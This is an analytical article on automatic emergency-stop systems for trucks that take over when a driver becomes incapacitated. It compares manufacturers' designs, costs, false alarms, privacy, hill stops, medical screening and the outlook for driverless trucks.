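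Buses had these systems before trucks did. Cotter (2018) reported that Hino would fit an emergency stop to its Selega sightseeing coach as standard, with switches for the driver, the tour guide and passengers. Truck versions followed in 2021. Isuzu made one optional on all its heavy Giga trucks in May, according to *Trucks* (2022), a yearly review by JSAE, Japan's society of automotive engineers. In June, Mitsubishi Fuso (2021) announced an emergency stop for its heavy Super Great and called it a first for trucks in Japan. Isuzu's system came a month earlier, but Fuso may have meant specifically stopping within the lane. *Trucks* also records that Hino fitted a system as standard to some medium-duty Rangers in August.

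In Europe, MAN sells SafeStop Assist for trucks, which works in five stages:

1. A sensor detects that steering movements have stopped. The steering wheel vibrates and a message appears.
2. A warning symbol and tone follow, with more vibration.
3. The truck brakes sharply twice to give the driver a physical warning.
4. The emergency stop begins, with lane guidance keeping the truck in its lane.
5. Once the truck is stationary, it selects neutral, applies the parking brake, switches on the cab lights and unlocks the doors.

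The last stage is better than in Toyota's cars, because rescuers can see the driver and get in. The way to cancel the stop is more worrying. The driver has to press the accelerator all the way to the floor (a kickdown). A healthy driver is unlikely to do this by accident, but somebody whose leg stiffens during a seizure might.

MAN (2024) describes SafeStop as a combination of driver monitoring, lane guidance and adaptive cruise control. SafeStop is standard or optional depending on the model, and MAN says it is the only manufacturer to offer such a system on all its new coaches.

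Fuso's system works only while the company's Level 2 system, Active Drive Assist 2, is on. If the steering wheel is inactive for about 60 seconds, the system sounds an alarm and starts to slow the truck. That wait is ten times as long as Euro NCAP's six-second threshold for closed eyes, and a truck at 80 km/h travels 1.3 km in that time. Lane centring and cruise control make the wait less dangerous, but not safe. The same system was due in the Mercedes-Benz Actros from June 2021. Mercedes-Benz Trucks says the current version can brake the truck to a standstill if the driver ignores a hands-off warning.

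Other trucks have much simpler equipment. Nissan offers a light truck with an optional switch that brakes it to a stop, sounds the horn and flashes the hazard lights. It also sells a camera system for the same truck that detects inattention and blows cold air at a very sleepy driver. But the automatic stop starts only when somebody presses the switch, so if a driver fainted while alone, the system would give warnings and blow cold air but the truck would keep moving.

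| Truck system | What starts the stop | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MAN SafeStop Assist | No steering movement, then ignored warnings | Standard or optional, depending on model |
| Mitsubishi Fuso Emergency Stop Assist | About 60 seconds without steering | Optional, and only while the Level 2 system is on |
| Mercedes-Benz Trucks Active Drive Assist 3 | Ignored hands-off warning | Part of a supervised driving system |
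| Nissan emergency stop | A switch | Optional |

Automatic takeover that works only while a Level 2 system is on serves truck drivers poorly. As in Toyota's cars, it doesn't protect anyone who steers by hand, and drivers who turn on the supervised system for protection have to watch it for hours on monotonous roads.

### UD Trucks and the driver with a towel

The Japanese manufacturer UD Trucks has published rare evidence of false interventions. Its takeover system uses a camera to assess the driver's posture, expression and face direction. In March 2026, the company's *EDSSについてのお知らせ* (2026) warned owners of Kazet and Condor trucks that the system may sound alarms or brake even when the driver is fit to continue. This can happen if strong sunlight falls on the driver or camera, if the driver is wearing glasses, a mask, a hat, a helmet or a towel, or if the driver leans forward, looks down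 or slouches.

These are ordinary conditions in a working truck. A system that mistakes a towel for illness would soon annoy drivers and could be dangerous if it braked on a motorway. UD Trucks does not publish how often such mistakes happen, so readers cannot tell from its notice whether the system meets the one-in-a-million-hours standard. But the company considered the problem important enough to release new software for the camera and controller.

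The update is meant to help the system judge posture more accurately, and it makes the system wait longer before braking. That should give healthy drivers more time to cancel, but at 80 km/h a vehicle with an unconscious driver travels another 22 metres for every extra second. The update takes about an hour at a dealer, and owners have to ask for it. Drivers who have had false alarms have good reason to ask, while others may not bother.

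The alarms and braking continue unless the driver presses a dedicated switch to cancel the stop. This largely prevents a convulsing driver from cancelling it by gripping the steering wheel, but a startled, healthy driver has to find the switch while the truck is slowing in traffic. The switch seems the better choice for trucks, because professional drivers can practise using it.

### The South African call for takeover in trucks

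In *Trucks Need Systems That Can Safely Take Over in an Emergency*, published on 12 January 2026, the trade publication SA Trucker called on manufacturers to put systems like Volkswagen's Emergency Assist in trucks and asked why they were not already standard. It argued that existing truck systems sound warnings or react to obstacles, but "a beep won't save the day" if the driver has blacked out. It said that Volvo, Scania, Mercedes, MAN, Hino and Isuzu have no excuse for not offering it in trucks, given that Volkswagen can make the technology work in a car.

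The article is right about the danger but wrong to say that truck manufacturers have not developed such systems. Four of the six companies it names, Mercedes, MAN, Hino and Isuzu, had already introduced one. Hino and Isuzu did so in Japan nearly five years earlier.

SA Trucker's complaint is more convincing if it is about what South African companies can buy. In a brochure for the South African market, UD Trucks (2023) advertises a camera that detects closed eyes and drowsiness, but the truck responds only with a message and a buzzer telling the driver to take a break. This is the kind of system that SA Trucker criticises, and UD Trucks sells takeover systems in Japan. Several existing products are also optional, so it is fair to ask why they are not standard.

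SA Trucker also presents takeover mainly as an answer to fatigue, but the truck would stop only once the driver had fallen asleep. Better rest and shorter hours would also prevent crashes by tired drivers who are still awake, and a company could use a takeover system as an excuse to keep tired drivers on the road.

### What each prevented crash would cost

The Japanese government pays half the cost when transport companies install takeover systems. According to MLIT, its 2026 budget covers them along with automatic emergency braking, alcohol interlocks and other safety equipment. A subsidy makes sense in principle, because the company pays for the equipment while much of the benefit goes to other road users.

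Whether the benefit justifies the total cost is less certain. In 2021, Fuso listed one 25-tonne Super Great at about 21.6 million yen. A takeover system that added 100,000 yen would raise that price by less than half a percent. If each system lasted ten years and there were one truck for each of Japan's 850,000 truck drivers, the annual cost would be 8.5 billion yen. Preventing the roughly 50 crashes in the earlier calculation would then cost 170 million yen per crash, or about 1.2 billion yen per injury crash.

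A system that seems cheap to the buyer of one truck can therefore be an expensive way to prevent crashes. The estimated cost per prevented crash would be much lower if the official reports missed most of the relevant crashes, or if the truck already had the necessary sensors, brakes and steering. In the second case, the extra cost would be mainly for software. If that cost were 10,000 yen per truck, each prevented crash would cost about 17 million yen.

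Emergency braking still deserves priority in trucks that have neither it nor automatic takeover. The ministry's target was to reduce rear-end crashes caused by trucks to 3,350 a year by 2025, and even that number is more than 50 times the number of truck crashes from illness in the 2024 reports. But once a truck has emergency braking and lane centring, leaving out the takeover function saves very little.

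### Older trucks and cameras in the cab

Trucks stay in service for many years, so a rule for new vehicles would take a long time to affect most of the fleet. Retrofitting a full system to an old truck would be difficult because the system needs to control the steering as well as the brakes. UD Trucks, for instance, introduced electronically controlled steering on its heavy Quon only in July 2021, as JSAE notes. A button that applies the brakes would be simpler to add, but it would usually stop the truck in a straight line, and most truck drivers have no passenger to press it.

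Privacy is a reasonable objection to cameras, especially in a cab where the driver may also eat and sleep. A steering sensor like MAN's avoids the problem but reacts more slowly and can wrongly classify a relaxed driver as unconscious. A camera system only has to detect whether the driver is responsive, so it can work without sending pictures to the employer. Companies that want drivers to accept cameras should guarantee in writing that no pictures will be sent to them, and should switch the cameras off when the truck is parked.

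Alternatives to automatic takeover can be more intrusive. One measure that Japanese companies reported after a driver's illness was a wristband that monitors the pulse and estimates fatigue. A manager phones the driver if the readings look abnormal. The wristband gives the employer continuous medical information about the driver, which a takeover system does not need to do.

### Stopping on a mountain pass

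SA Trucker gives the hypothetical example of a driver blacking out in a loaded truck on Van Reenen's Pass, on the main road between Johannesburg and Durban. A steep descent is probably the worst place for a truck driver to lose consciousness, and one of the hardest places to stop the truck safely. Bends make a straight-line stop dangerous, there may be no usable shoulder, and hot brakes work less well.

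The truck must then stay stopped. On a 5% slope, gravity pulls a 56-tonne truck downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 2.8 tonnes. If the brakes released, the truck would reach about 30 km/h within 100 metres, and the unconscious driver could not stop it.

In a defect notice for one heavy truck, MLIT describes a takeover system that failed to keep the brakes applied after stopping the vehicle, so the truck could roll on a slope. A fault in the control software caused this, and the remedy was to reprogram every affected truck. MAN's design addresses this risk by applying the parking brake automatically.

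The objection is a better reason to test the systems carefully on hills than to leave them out. A truck stopped on a blind bend is dangerous, but letting it run away would create danger at every bend further down. Designers could also have the system use map data to stop on a straighter section if one is close and the brakes and lane guidance are working normally.

### Medical screening or driverless trucks

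Medical screening can find an illness before it causes a crash, and treatment benefits the driver as well as everyone else. Screening might have prevented a crash in Nagoya in August 2022, when a bus hit a divider on an expressway, overturned and caught fire, killing the driver and a passenger. Investigators thought the driver probably had sleep apnoea. An aptitude test had indicated a very high risk of it, but the company overlooked the result and never arranged a medical test.

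Medical screening cannot catch every driver at risk. In January 2021, a Tokyo taxi driver had a brain haemorrhage, drove through a red light at about 55 km/h and hit six pedestrians, killing one. The driver had undergone a routine medical check less than a month earlier, and the doctor knew about the high blood pressure but did not flag the driver as needing special attention. The driver had shown signs of illness for about ten minutes before the crash, which was long enough for the driver to stop or for a passenger with an emergency button to press it.

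Screening also has a base-rate problem. If a test flagged 5% of truck drivers, 42,500 people would need further examination, compared with 63 reported crashes a year. That may still be worthwhile for their health, but it would be hard on drivers who lost work because of a false result. Japanese companies that do not screen mostly say it costs too much or that they cannot spare the staff. The government now pays half the cost of screening for small and medium-sized companies too, which seems right, because screening reduces the number of drivers who collapse, while takeover systems limit the damage when one does.

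Driverless trucks would remove the problem, but not soon. Mizuho Bank (2025) describes trials on Japan's Shin-Tomei Expressway that ran until December 2025, with introduction planned from fiscal 2026. The trucks drove at Level 4 in a section with special support for automated vehicles and at Level 2 on the rest of the route. Isuzu's programme includes remote monitoring staff and a safety crew, and its second stage begins only in 2027, according to ZigWheels' *Isuzu to start public autonomous truck demo in Japan by Jan. 2026*.

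Most trucks will therefore have human drivers for years, and some of those drivers will have to supervise Level 2 systems during the transition. A driverless truck must also be able to stop itself safely when something fails. Much of the engineering for takeover systems, such as keeping a long trailer in its lane and holding it on a hill, would still be useful in driverless trucks.
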